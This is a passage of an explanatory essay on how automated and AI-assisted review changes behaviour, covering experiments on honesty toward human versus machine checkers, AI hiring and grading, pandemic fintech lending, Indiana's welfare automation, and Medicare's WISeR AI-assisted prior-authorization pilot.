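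The best-known case of an insurer dropping its reviews is United HealthCare, which announced in 1999 that it would end advance approval. The reviews had cost the company $100 million by some accounts and $128 million by others. In a pilot without the reviews, patients' use of services reportedly stayed stable.

The pilot is weaker evidence than it sounds because United HealthCare also stepped up its profiling of doctors, which compares how much care each one orders with how much their colleagues order. Doctors no longer had to ask for approval or risk refusal, but one who ordered far more scans than others could still expect to hear from the company, so some of the deterrence remained.

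Doctors in practices where United mattered less may hardly have noticed the change among the demands of other insurers. At one orthopaedic practice in Chicago, only 11 of the 29 doctors had contracts with the company. But a family doctor in Michigan got about 30 percent of her work from a plan that United managed. She told the trade magazine Medical Economics that the change, together with a new plan that gave patients direct access to care, had saved her staff a "significant" amount of time on the phone. A stomach specialist in Rhode Island, for whom United was one of the two biggest payers, was also pleased.

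Use could therefore have stayed stable for a while even if the review had been deterring unsound requests. The effect might have been larger if every insurer had dropped review at the same time, which didn't happen in 1999. Medical directors at rival insurers told Heimoff they felt little pressure to follow. One of them, Sam Ho of PacifiCare, said doctors and employers had barely reacted and that his company had always let doctors make these decisions.

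UnitedHealth later went back to requiring advance approval for some care. By 2017 its Pennsylvania plan required it for young children's ADHD drugs, and the company has also required it for outpatient scans. It is unclear whether the company had seen unsound requests increase in the meantime. Brot and colleagues point out that insurers can have other reasons to require approval, such as discouraging people who need expensive drugs from joining the plan, or rewarding a drug company for a rebate by making its competitors' products harder to get.

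## Do people submit different work when a machine judges it?

An insurer that hands its reviews to an AI can keep the same form and the same check, but doctors will know that an AI is reading their requests. The doctors in New York who got sham reviews thought a person was reading theirs, so their behaviour can't show how doctors would respond to an AI reviewer. The most relevant experiments come from outside medicine and involve coins, photographs and job applications.

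### Ten coin tosses

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, mostly at home, and report the results. Each reported win earned 2 Swiss francs, about $2. Nobody else could see the coin, so a student could claim ten wins and collect 20 francs.

The researchers couldn't tell which students had lied, but they could estimate how much lying there was in a group. Honest students win half of their tosses on average. If students also report a share m of their losing tosses as wins, the share of wins they report is

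p = ½ + ½·m, so m = 2p − 1

The researchers randomly assigned students to four ways of reporting.

| | Wins reported | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a researcher | about 54% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a researcher | about 56% | 11.8% |
| Voice call with a recording | about 60% | 20.2% |
| Online form | about 62% | 23.4% |

Students lied about three times as often on the form as on a call with a person. The text chat reduced lying about as much as the call did, but recordings of the researchers' voices made little difference. The researchers knew every student's name in all four groups, so anonymity can't explain the results. Lying seems to have depended on whether a live person received the report.

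If doctors already type their requests into an insurer's website, automating the review may therefore reduce this effect only slightly. Replacing a nurse who questions doctors by phone could make more difference.

Speaking to a person mainly prevented big lies. Students claimed six or seven winning tosses about equally often whether they reported to a person or a machine. But 8.4 percent of those who reported to a person claimed eight or more, compared with 20.9 percent of those who reported to a machine. If everyone were honest, about 5.5 percent would report that many. By analogy, a doctor on the phone to a nurse might still round five weeks of physical therapy up to six, but would hesitate to report therapy that never happened.

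### Embarrassment and the fear of getting caught

The students in Zurich had no reason to fear getting caught, because nobody could prove that they had lied and the researchers had promised not to ask any questions. Cautious students cheated no less than others, even when talking to a person, which suggests that fear of punishment didn't influence them. In a separate survey, people who imagined taking part said they would care much less about making a good impression on the recording than on a researcher. Embarrassment is therefore the most likely explanation.

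Becker's rule for deterrence leaves out this kind of embarrassment, but it is easy to add. A person makes a false claim if

g > d·F + s

where g is the gain, d the chance of detection, F the penalty and s the discomfort of making the claim to someone. The village officials in Indonesia who feared a public reading of the auditors' findings were worried about embarrassment after detection, which is part of F. People can feel the discomfort in s even if nobody ever finds out.

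Suppose a doctor would gain $100 from a false claim, but getting caught would cost them $400. A nurse detects 5 percent of false claims, so the expected penalty is $20. If lying to the nurse feels as bad as losing $90, the doctor stays honest. An AI that detects 15 percent raises the expected penalty to $60, but if the doctor feels no embarrassment in front of it, they gain $40 on average by lying. To deter this doctor, the AI would have to detect more than 25 percent of false claims, over five times the nurse's rate.

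In *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, Protte and Djawadi (2025) ran an experiment in which the checker could detect and punish lies. Each of 170 students at a German university drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student per session then won €15 times the reported number. Unknown to the students, nearly all the cards were 2s, so the researchers could identify the liars.

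Either a researcher or a computer program then decided whether to check the winner's card and punish a lie. Each point of exaggeration added 10 percentage points to the chance of punishment. A student who drew a 2 could win €30 by telling the truth. Claiming a 6 instead gave a 60 percent chance of €90 and a 40 percent chance of €15, or €60 on average. Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would make the decisions.

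| | Honest | Exaggerated, but not to 6 | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules known, human checker | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Rules known, machine checker | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Rules hidden, human checker | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Rules hidden, machine checker | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The type of checker made no visible difference when students knew the rules, but when they didn't, more than twice as many claimed a 6 to the machine as to the person. The average exaggeration, counting honest students as zero, was 2.2 points for the machine with hidden rules and between 1.1 and 1.2 points in the other three groups.

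When the rules were hidden, students facing the machine may have felt less embarrassed, or they may have thought the machine was less likely to catch them. Protte and Djawadi didn't ask students how likely they thought they were to be caught. Most students said that humans make more mistakes than machines, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But among students who lied, those who thought their type of checker made more mistakes than the other type told bigger lies, so beliefs about detection probably mattered too.

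In Zurich, a live person made students more honest even though detection was impossible, so embarrassment alone seems able to influence people. The German results suggest that embarrassment matters less when people can work out their chances of being caught. But each group had only about 40 students, so even when students knew the rules, the true shares of liars could differ by 20 percentage points. A researcher also looked at the winner's card in every group, which may have made the machine seem more human.

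Protte and Djawadi recommend that organisations explain how their automated checks work. An insurer that did so might discourage the biggest lies, but it would also help people calculate how much they can safely exaggerate. Small exaggerations were more common when students knew the rules.

### Writing for a different reader

A change of reader can also affect people who don't intend to lie. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT (GPT-4o) would. Each caption in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned $1. Writers competed only with others who had the same kind of judge, so believing that ChatGPT graded generously gave them no reason to make less effort.

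Both ChatGPT and a group of three graduate students then graded every caption.

| | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, but mainly because they were 22 characters longer. An extra 100 characters raised the human grade by about one point, so the added length should have raised it by about 0.22, but the actual difference was only 0.10. Captions written for ChatGPT were therefore worse than other captions of the same length, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation depending on the measure of quality.

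Whether this matters depends on what the captions are for. A client who wanted full descriptions would have been slightly better off with the captions written for ChatGPT, at least according to the human graders. A medical reviewer with limited time would find longer files with less information in each line a nuisance. The effect on quality is also small compared with the savings, since the human graders cost $6,480 and ChatGPT cost $11.67.

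The doubling in pasted text, some of which was probably written by AI, may be due to a few people. 26 writers pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and they account for around three quarters of all the pasting. About ten more such people in the ChatGPT group would be enough to explain the difference. Pasting can't explain the lower quality, because pasted captions tended to get better grades.

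Pride may be part of the explanation. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, people judged by a human averaged 4.41 out of 5, while those judged by ChatGPT averaged 4.09. If doctors feel similarly, some may take less care over a request that only a machine will read, even if they would never lie in it.

People also try to guess what will score well with an AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found across twelve studies with 13,342 participants that people described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them. In one study, 1,166 people chosen to resemble the American population imagined applying for a job. The average person with an AI assessor came across as more analytical than about 62 percent of those with a human assessor (a difference of 0.30 standard deviations).

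The effect was 0.44 standard deviations among 513 people who imagined applying to a college, and 0.25 among 278 freelancers who answered a real advertisement for an event planner. The researchers couldn't fully randomise which advertisement the freelancers saw. In another study, 1,789 people ranked their own qualities to earn a place in a research pool. The effect was clear but small, with a correlation of 0.11 between having an AI assessor and ranking analytical qualities higher.

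To see how this could change who gets a job, the researchers asked 1,138 people to describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human and 5.85 for an AI. If an employer required a score above 6, 27 percent of them would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Some of that 27 percent is probably noise, because people's answers vary from day to day.

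Younger people adjusted more, and there was no clear effect among those over about 62. An employer who picked the ten most analytical applicants would therefore be selecting partly for people's guesses about AI. If everyone had adjusted by the same amount, the employer would pick the same ten as without AI. In medicine, doctors who made the same guess might fill their requests with test scores and leave out their own impression of the patient, even when that was the best reason for the scan.

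This problem looks fairly easy to fix. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why their expectations about the AI might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When the researchers suggested that the AI might also be able to judge emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. Telling people that an AI would make the first assessment and a human the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. That arrangement resembles the one in states where an AI can approve treatment but only a professional can refuse it.

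### Who chooses the machine

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who would face a machine. In practice, people can often choose between calling an office and using its website. Maréchal and colleagues studied this choice with 380 other students, who tossed a coin ten times and reported the results on an online form. The students then chose whether to report another ten tosses on the form or in a call with a researcher, and almost exactly half chose each.

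Students who claimed more wins were more likely to choose the form. Each claimed win above five raised the chance by about 6 percentage points, so a student who claimed ten wins was about 30 points more likely to choose it than one who claimed five. Some students with high scores were just lucky, but luck with a coin gave them no reason to avoid a phone call. Dishonest students might also be shyer, although the researchers think this kind of hidden difference is unlikely to explain the result.

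Maréchal and colleagues assigned the students to groups at random in the first experiment, so the groups contained similar people who said different things. In the second experiment the students chose their own groups, so the results show who chose each one.

Suppose an insurer adds an AI service alongside its phone line and finds more false claims in the requests sent to the AI than in those made by phone. Doctors may be lying more, or the ones who already lied may have switched from the phone. If they have only switched, the total number of false claims hasn't changed. If the insurer closes the phone line, doctors can no longer choose between the two, but those who were honest only because they had to speak to a person may start to lie.

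Maréchal and colleagues suggest that organisations could offer both human and automated service and look more closely at people who avoid human contact. This could save money on investigations, but it would also cast suspicion on people who avoid contact because they are shy, hard of hearing or busy during office hours. An organisation known for its automated service might also attract more dishonest customers.

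An applicant's choice of interviewer can also reveal something about their ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Reshidi on 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Some were interviewed by a human, some by a voice AI, and some could choose. Humans made all the hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report that 78 percent of those with a choice picked the AI, and that applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so.

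Because most people picked the AI, choosing it reveals little about an applicant, while choosing the human reveals more. Suppose half of the applicants are weak, and 84 percent of weak applicants and 72 percent of strong ones choose the AI. Then 54 percent of those who choose the AI are weak, compared with 36 percent of those who choose the human.

Jabarian and Reshidi used a model to work out who gains when applicants are offered the choice. If the employer ignores what applicants choose, applicants gain and the employer loses, because it hires more people, including more who are a poor match. If the employer takes the choice into account without applicants knowing, it hires better people and weaker applicants lose out. If everyone knows that the choice counts, the employer and strong applicants gain slightly, but weaker applicants are still worse off than under random assignment. An insurer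 that let doctors choose their reviewer would also have to decide whether to treat the choice as evidence.

People sometimes perform better for a machine. Another Chicago Booth article on AI interviews reports that applicants spoke more clearly to the AI and gave more relevant information, and that those who got the job also did well with human customers. Unlike the caption graders, an interviewer can ask for missing information, so an AI that questioned doctors about their requests might get better answers than one that only graded forms.

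Others stay away when they hear that AI is involved. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when they knew that AI would match them with employers than when they thought people would. The 78 percent who chose the AI interviewer had already applied, so that figure doesn't measure how many others the AI would have discouraged from applying. Doctors whose patients are already insured have less freedom to go elsewhere, but they can still decide not to ask.

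### Small stakes and older machines

Most participants in these experiments could gain only a few dollars by cheating or trying harder, and nobody's health or career was at risk. Larger sums might tempt more people to cheat, but a doctor who falsified a patient's records could lose far more than a student who lied about a coin. Coin-tossing games do predict some real misconduct, such as fare dodging and absence from work. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a study in which bank customers with loans defaulted less often if they got a personal call than if they got only a letter. This suggests human contact can matter when more money is involved, although the study wasn't an experiment. But they also mention two earlier experiments that found no significant difference between reporting by phone and by computer.

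The machines were also simple by current standards. The Zurich students took part in 2013 and 2014, and their "machine" was a web form or a set of recordings. Protte and Djawadi cite research in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital character that seemed aware of what was happening than when alone, so an AI that holds a conversation might cause more embarrassment than a recording. It may still cause less than a person would, since Protte and Djawadi also cite an experiment in which people were more honest with a human than with a chatbot.

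Most participants also dealt with their AI judge only once or twice and had to guess how it worked. A doctor's office that sends requests all year would rely less on general beliefs about machines and adapt to what this one rewards, becoming more like the German students who knew the rules. Experience is less likely to restore embarrassment, because learning how an AI works gives people no obvious reason to feel judged by it.

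## What happened when approval itself was automated?

Lenders, welfare offices and insurers have automated approvals that people's businesses, incomes and health depended on. Most used ordinary software or changed a procedure. Results from AI are only beginning to appear, mainly in health insurance.

### Pandemic loans

The Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to American businesses during the Covid pandemic. Private lenders decided which firms to serve, but the government took the loss if a loan went bad. Some lenders were traditional banks, and others were fintech lenders, which lend online and automate much of the work. Since lenders had no credit risk to assess, they mainly needed software to process applications, and that software didn't have to be AI.

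Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, flagged loans with signs of misreporting by borrowers. These signs were unregistered businesses, multiple businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with those in another government programme. The flagged loans were concentrated in certain fintech lenders, and seven other measures supported this pattern.

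About 12 percent of all loans had at least one flag, compared with 23 percent of fintech loans, according to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at Griffin and Kruger's university. The flagged loans came to $64 billion, or about 8 percent of the money, so they were smaller than average. A flag doesn't prove fraud, since a couple might run two honest businesses from the same house. Griffin has a commercial interest in the subject because he also heads a consulting firm that investigates financial fraud, as he told Congress (Griffin, 2022), but many of the flags come from public data that others can check.

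Suspicious lending by fintech companies in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. Dishonest applicants may have learned which lenders asked few questions. Lenders may also have relaxed their checks, and fintech companies' share of the market grew. Loan records can't separate these explanations because they leave out people who never applied and applicants who were refused.

The Cato Institute, a free-market research group, blames the programme's design, arguing that the government guarantee removed lenders' reason to review risks carefully and that the agency in charge did little checking itself. Kruger similarly said that a middleman should have some exposure to fraud. But traditional banks had the same guarantee and fewer flagged loans, perhaps partly because they already knew many of their customers. Automation can't be the whole explanation either, because the problem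 was much worse at some fintech lenders than at others.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. Small and mid-sized banks were the least likely to lend to them. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms increased. This last result compares the same banks before and after automation, so it doesn't depend on other differences between banks and fintech companies.

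Howell and colleagues conclude that automation made smaller loans possible, let banks serve a wider area and removed human bias from decisions. For example, suppose a bank earns a 5 percent fee on each loan and spends $500 in staff time processing it. The bank loses money on any loan below $10,000. If software cuts the processing cost to $50, a loan of just over $1,000 becomes profitable. The bank could start serving very small firms even if nobody's attitudes had changed.

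Automation may also change who asks. A shop owner who expects the local bank to turn her away might apply online instead. But Howell and colleagues found that differences in how firms applied couldn't fully explain their results, and neither could fraud rates, the firms' performance or their existing relationships with banks. Lenders' own choices seem to have mattered too.

Both studies can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose either a bank that works by hand or an automated lender serves 1,000 firms that want a loan.

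| | Want a loan | Get one from the bank | Get one from the automated lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, known to the bank | 700 | 650 | 680 |
| Eligible, small and unknown to the bank | 200 | 40 | 180 |
| Ineligible | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Ineligible firms' share of loans | | 1.4% | 9.5% |

The automated lender serves 170 more eligible firms, most of them small, and 80 more ineligible ones. Griffin and colleagues tried to detect loans like those in the third row, while Howell and colleagues studied firms that were more often in the second row. Neither result shows whether automation did more good than harm, which depends on how much the loans helped eligible firms and how much the loans to ineligible firms cost.

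Better software could also screen out some ineligible firms. Griffin and Kruger found suspicious loans by comparing loan records with other public databases, and a lender could run some of the same comparisons before paying out, without lengthening the application. But a rule against unregistered businesses might exclude an honest one-person firm that never had to register.

### Slower loans

Automated approval is usually faster, and speed can matter even if the lender makes the same decisions. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied a digital lender in Mexico and found that borrowers were 21 percent less likely to default when they waited twenty hours for their money instead of ten. The study did not compare methods of approval.

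Slower loan delivery could reduce defaults by changing who borrows or by changing how the same people behave. Suppose 1,000 people borrow, 800 of them careful and 200 hasty. With fast delivery, 10 percent of the careful borrowers and 60 percent of the hasty borrowers default. The table shows two ways defaults could fall by 21 percent.

| | Careful borrowers | Hasty borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
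|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 800 | 200 | 80 + 120 | 20% |
| Slow delivery, some hasty people leave | 800 | 105 | 80 + 63 | 15.8% |
| Slow delivery, hasty people repay better | 800 | 200 | 80 + 78 | 15.8% |

If hasty people leave, 95 people go without a loan, including 38 who would have repaid. If they stay and repay better, everyone still gets a loan. A lender that looked only at its default rate couldn't tell which had happened.

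Burlando and colleagues compared people just on either side of a cut-off, as the ADHD study did with patients' ages. This comparison works as long as borrowers don't know about the cut-off or time their applications around it. The result is therefore better evidence that waiting changes what people do after they apply than that it changes who applies. Borrowers might spend the money more sensibly, or some might cancel during the extra ten hours.

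Burlando and colleagues suggest that lenders could delay some loans on purpose. If a lender announced the delay, though, people could go to a faster competitor, and those with real emergencies might be the most likely to leave. The effect on who borrows could then differ from what the study found.

Faster medical approvals could also affect patients whose doctors would have requested approval anyway. A patient whose back pain eases during a two-week wait may cancel a scan that they might already have had with instant approval. But two extra weeks can harm a patient in severe pain much more than ten extra hours harm most borrowers.

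### Models that learned from careful lenders

Software that learns from past approvals can fail if the people who gave those approvals checked something that isn't in the data. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this problem in securitized American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. Lenders made these home loans to people with weak credit records, then bundled the loans and sold them to investors.

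Investors received certain facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score, and could use them in a statistical model, much simpler than modern AI, to estimate the risk of default. Lenders could also learn things that investors never saw, such as whether a borrower's job looked secure, and a lender that kept its loans had good reason to find out. As securitization grew and lenders sold more of their loans, they had more reason to make loans that looked good on the reported facts, even if other information suggested the borrower was risky. Models fitted to older loans then predicted too few defaults.

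For example, suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for a mortgage. Of these, 80 have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, while 20 have insecure jobs and a 40 percent chance. If u is the share of approved borrowers with insecure jobs, the default rate for that credit score is

0.05·(1 − u) + 0.40·u

Of 100 loan applicants with the same score, 20 have insecure jobs. A loan officer who asks about jobs turns away 15 of those 20. Of the 85 who get loans, 6 default, so a model trained on those loans predicts a default rate of about 7 percent for people with this score. When the officer stops asking, all 100 get loans and 12 default, which raises the default rate to 12 percent even though the applicants are the same.

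Suppose mortgage brokers then hear that nobody asks about jobs and bring in another 20 people with insecure jobs. Now 20 of the 120 borrowers default, or about 17 percent. The weaker review accounts for the rise from 7 to 12 percent, and the change in who applies accounts for the further rise to 17 percent. The model still predicts 7 percent, because everyone has the same credit score.

Securitization was only one reason mortgage models failed. House prices also fell much more than most analysts had expected, and other default models have failed when lenders hardly securitized such loans.

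An insurer could make the same mistake when it trains an AI on old approvals. Nurses may have phoned doctors about those requests without recording every answer. If a file mentions six weeks of physical therapy, the approval may have been sound partly because a nurse had asked what the therapy involved. Once nurses stop calling, the same words in a new file are weaker evidence. Testing the AI on old files wouldn't reveal the problem.

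### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Automation can also make it harder to apply. In Indiana, IBM took over the processing of applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid in two thirds of the state's counties. According to Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, websites and phone lines replaced meetings with local caseworkers. People had to resubmit all their proof of eligibility, the rules allowed no errors, and callers waited a long time to speak to anyone. The system combined ordinary software with a change of procedure, and the procedure seems to have caused much of the trouble.

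Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used differences in how the counties were treated as a natural experiment. Automation reduced the number of people receiving benefits, with larger reductions in poorer counties and in counties that switched earlier.

Among new applicants, the burden mainly kept out the less needy, as the theory of ordeals predicts. But among recipients who had to prove that they still qualified, it mainly removed the more needy. Wu and Meyer point out that a study of average changes would miss this difference.

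A burden can improve targeting among new applicants and worsen it among existing recipients, yet seem to have no effect overall. Suppose 100 new applicants with an average income of $14,000 give up, and another 100 people with an average income of $6,000 lose their benefits at renewal. The average income of the people who go without is $10,000. If that is also the average for everyone in the programme, the two effects cancel out in the combined figure.

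People already receiving benefits may have relied on their caseworkers for help, and the poorest or least educated may have found it hardest to manage without them. In the Pennsylvania food-stamp experiment, by contrast, the charity helped people apply. An AI that rejected files over any small error would be more like Indiana's system.

Wu and Meyer report that much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state scrapped IBM's system. Making applications easier again may therefore not bring people back quickly, especially if they expect the same trouble as before or don't hear about the change.

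### Instant answers from health insurers

As part of a wider effort to improve prior authorization, American health insurers aim to issue 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time in 2027. These instant approvals could come from AI or from simple software that compares a request with a checklist. MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* that 50 major insurers promised in 2025 to rein in prior authorization. Almost a year later, industry studies showed that they had cut it by a little over 10 percent.

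The goal applies to approvals, so refusals could still take longer. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* reports that the insurer approved 40,522 of 42,983 non-urgent requests in 2025, or 94 percent, and refused 2,461. If all of these requests had been electronic, and 80 percent of the approvals but none of the refusals had come instantly, about 10,600 requests would have taken longer, and 23 percent of those would have been refused. A doctor who didn't get an instant answer would know that the chance of refusal had risen from 6 percent to 23 percent.

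Some doctors would respond by sending better evidence or dropping an unsound request. Others might change the wording until the request went through instantly. The insurer's staff might never see those instant approvals, so a record of quick approvals wouldn't show which response was more common.

Refusal rates for prior authorization ranged from 2 to 25 percent across insurers in 2025, according to KFF's analysis of data that the government had forced them to release (Hughes 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). An insurer at either end of this range could meet the goal for instant approvals.

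These new data could help roughly measure whether faster answers attract more requests. If an insurer received 40,000 requests in 2025 and 50,000 in 2027 for the same treatments and a similar group of patients, the easier process might partly explain the increase. But insurers are also removing treatments from their approval lists, so the total could fall even if doctors requested each remaining treatment more often. The totals also can't show whether any extra requests were sound.

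### Medicare's new AI-assisted check

Private insurers promise fewer and faster reviews, while Medicare is adding reviews to its traditional public scheme. Its WISeR pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. In the pilot, private technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments such as nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member in 2023, compared with 0.01 in traditional Medicare.

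CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says it chose treatments with a history of fraud, waste or inappropriate use for its WISeR model. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) also cites the largely favourable evaluation of prior authorization for ambulance rides. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS says it wants requests approved automatically wherever possible and most answered within 72 hours. A clinician must review every refusal. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

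A doctor may treat the patient without asking first, but the claim then goes through a review before Medicare pays, and the doctor risks not being paid for treatment already given. If fewer requests come in, doctors may be proposing fewer treatments, or they may be choosing the later review.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. This formula, which PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes from CMS's rules, leaves out requests that doctors never make. A company that receives 10 percent of the savings would earn $1,700, before any adjustment, for refusing a $17,000 nerve stimulator. If the doctor expects a refusal and never asks, Medicare saves the same $17,000 but the company earns nothing.

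CMS has tried to limit companies' incentive to refuse sound requests. Companies earn nothing from a refusal if a patient or doctor successfully appeals it, and CMS can remove companies that make too many mistakes. But low quality scores reduce their pay by only 5 to 10 percent, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. EFF opposes reviews like this without stronger safeguards, though many of its figures come from CMS documents.

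Early results were poor in several states. Some of the figures come from Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, and the Texas figures come from Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

| What happened | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|
| In Texas, reviewers approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after a person had reviewed them | The Washington Post, which EFF cited |
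| Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them refused more than it approved | CMS records that EFF obtained |
| In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days | A letter from CMS to the company |
| One request had no answer for 83 days | A status report that EFF obtained |
| In Washington, approval alone took four to eight weeks, when whole procedures had once taken about two | An April survey of 16 hospitals by their state association |

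The Texas figures imply that people approved about 22 of every 38 requests that hadn't passed at first. This suggests that human review prevented many wrong refusals, although some requests may have improved in the meantime. The Texas rates aren't directly comparable with the 92 percent in Medicare Advantage, because CMS chose treatments it considered prone to misuse and doctors were still learning the rules.

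The delays had several causes besides AI. Companies blamed the rushed start, and one said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews. In Ohio, the online portal still wasn't working a month after it was due to open. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients described the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape. CMS's letters don't show what happened to individual patients, but medical staff in Ohio reported patients crying in pain while waiting.

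Before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready. It is unclear whether Innovaccer did. If it did, Ohio briefly had something like New York's sham review, except that the doctors may have known about it. The complaints about waiting would then show that automatic approval doesn't remove the burden if the answer never arrives.

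### Is anyone measuring the missing requests?

CMS collects some of the necessary data. The head of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that CMS tracks the number of claims under review and the share refused. CMS chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others, and the EFF records include contracts for evaluating and monitoring the pilot. But in February 2026, KFF wrote that it was still unclear how CMS would judge the pilot's success. In June, Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

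None of the figures in the table measures how many treatments doctors stopped proposing. Counting requests before and after the launch wouldn't help, because doctors hardly ever had to request approval for these treatments before 2026. The evaluators could compare how many patients received the treatments before and after the launch. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) gives a baseline of about 207,500 patients in the six states in 2024. If the number fell by 40,000 more than the trend in other states would predict, and reviewers had issued final refusals to 15,000 patients, the other 25,000 would probably have gone without treatment because nobody requested approval. The evaluators would still have to find out how many of those 25,000 needed the treatment.

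Skin substitutes make the comparison harder. They accounted for 83 percent of national spending on the pilot's treatments in 2024. In January 2026, Medicare also cut its payment for most of them to about $127 per square centimetre, from an average of $1,470 in 2024, which CMS expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 percent. Clinics might stop offering skin substitutes because of the lower payment, so comparing the six states only with their own past could make the whole fall look like an effect of the AI-assisted review. The price cut applies everywhere, so comparing them with other states can help separate the two effects, but only if clinics there used skin substitutes in similar ways.

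The pilot may not last long enough for a full evaluation. The current federal spending law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents in Congress could use the next one to stop the pilot.

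## What happens when AI makes requests cheap to produce?

Doctors, job seekers and researchers can now have AI write their requests, while people still do most of the reviewing. If the effort of writing deterred some people from asking, more requests will arrive. A careful, detailed request may also become weaker evidence, because reviewers can no longer assume that someone put effort into it.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why effort can be informative. A worker who writes a detailed letter about a job may convince an employer that she is good, even if the employer can't check anything in it. Economists call this signalling. It works if strong workers find the letter worth writing and weak ones don't:

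k·c(strong) < B < k·c(weak)

Here k is the number of pages the employer expects, c is the dollar value of the time and effort a worker puts into each page, and B is what a worker gains if the employer thinks they are strong. The table uses assumed values of $20 for B and, for c, $5 for a strong worker and $30 for a weak one. The weak worker's c may be higher because they first have to find out what the job involves.

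| | Cost to a strong worker | Cost to a weak worker | Who writes the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page, no AI | $5 | $30 | Strong workers |
| One page, AI halves the work | $2.50 | $15 | Everyone |
| Two pages, AI halves the work | $5 | $30 | Strong workers |
| Any length, AI does all the work | $0 | $0 | Everyone |

In the second row, the letter still takes weak workers six times as much effort, but too little to deter them. The employer can deter them again by asking for more pages, unless writing takes no effort at all. In that case, if half of the applicants are strong, an employer who could once be sure that anyone who sent a letter was strong now has only a 50 percent chance of being right.

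Under the submission rule described earlier, the form took everyone the same effort, and it deterred unsound requests only because reviewers refused them more often than sound ones. Spence's signal can work even if the reviewer has no other way to tell good requests from bad, but only if the work is harder for some people than for others.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people around the world bid for short jobs. It studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average proposal was 89 words long and took about a minute and a half, including reading the advertisement.

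To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task's complexity, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific scores counted double, but they dropped to zero if the worker had copied more than 96 percent of the proposal from another one. The final scale ran from 0 to 18, so a fluent proposal that could have gone to any employer scored at most about 5. In a small test, the model's scores differed from human readers' scores no more than the readers' scores differed from each other.

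The table shows what Galdin and Silbert observed. Apart from the number of applications, the later figures cover jobs from late March 2024 onwards.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
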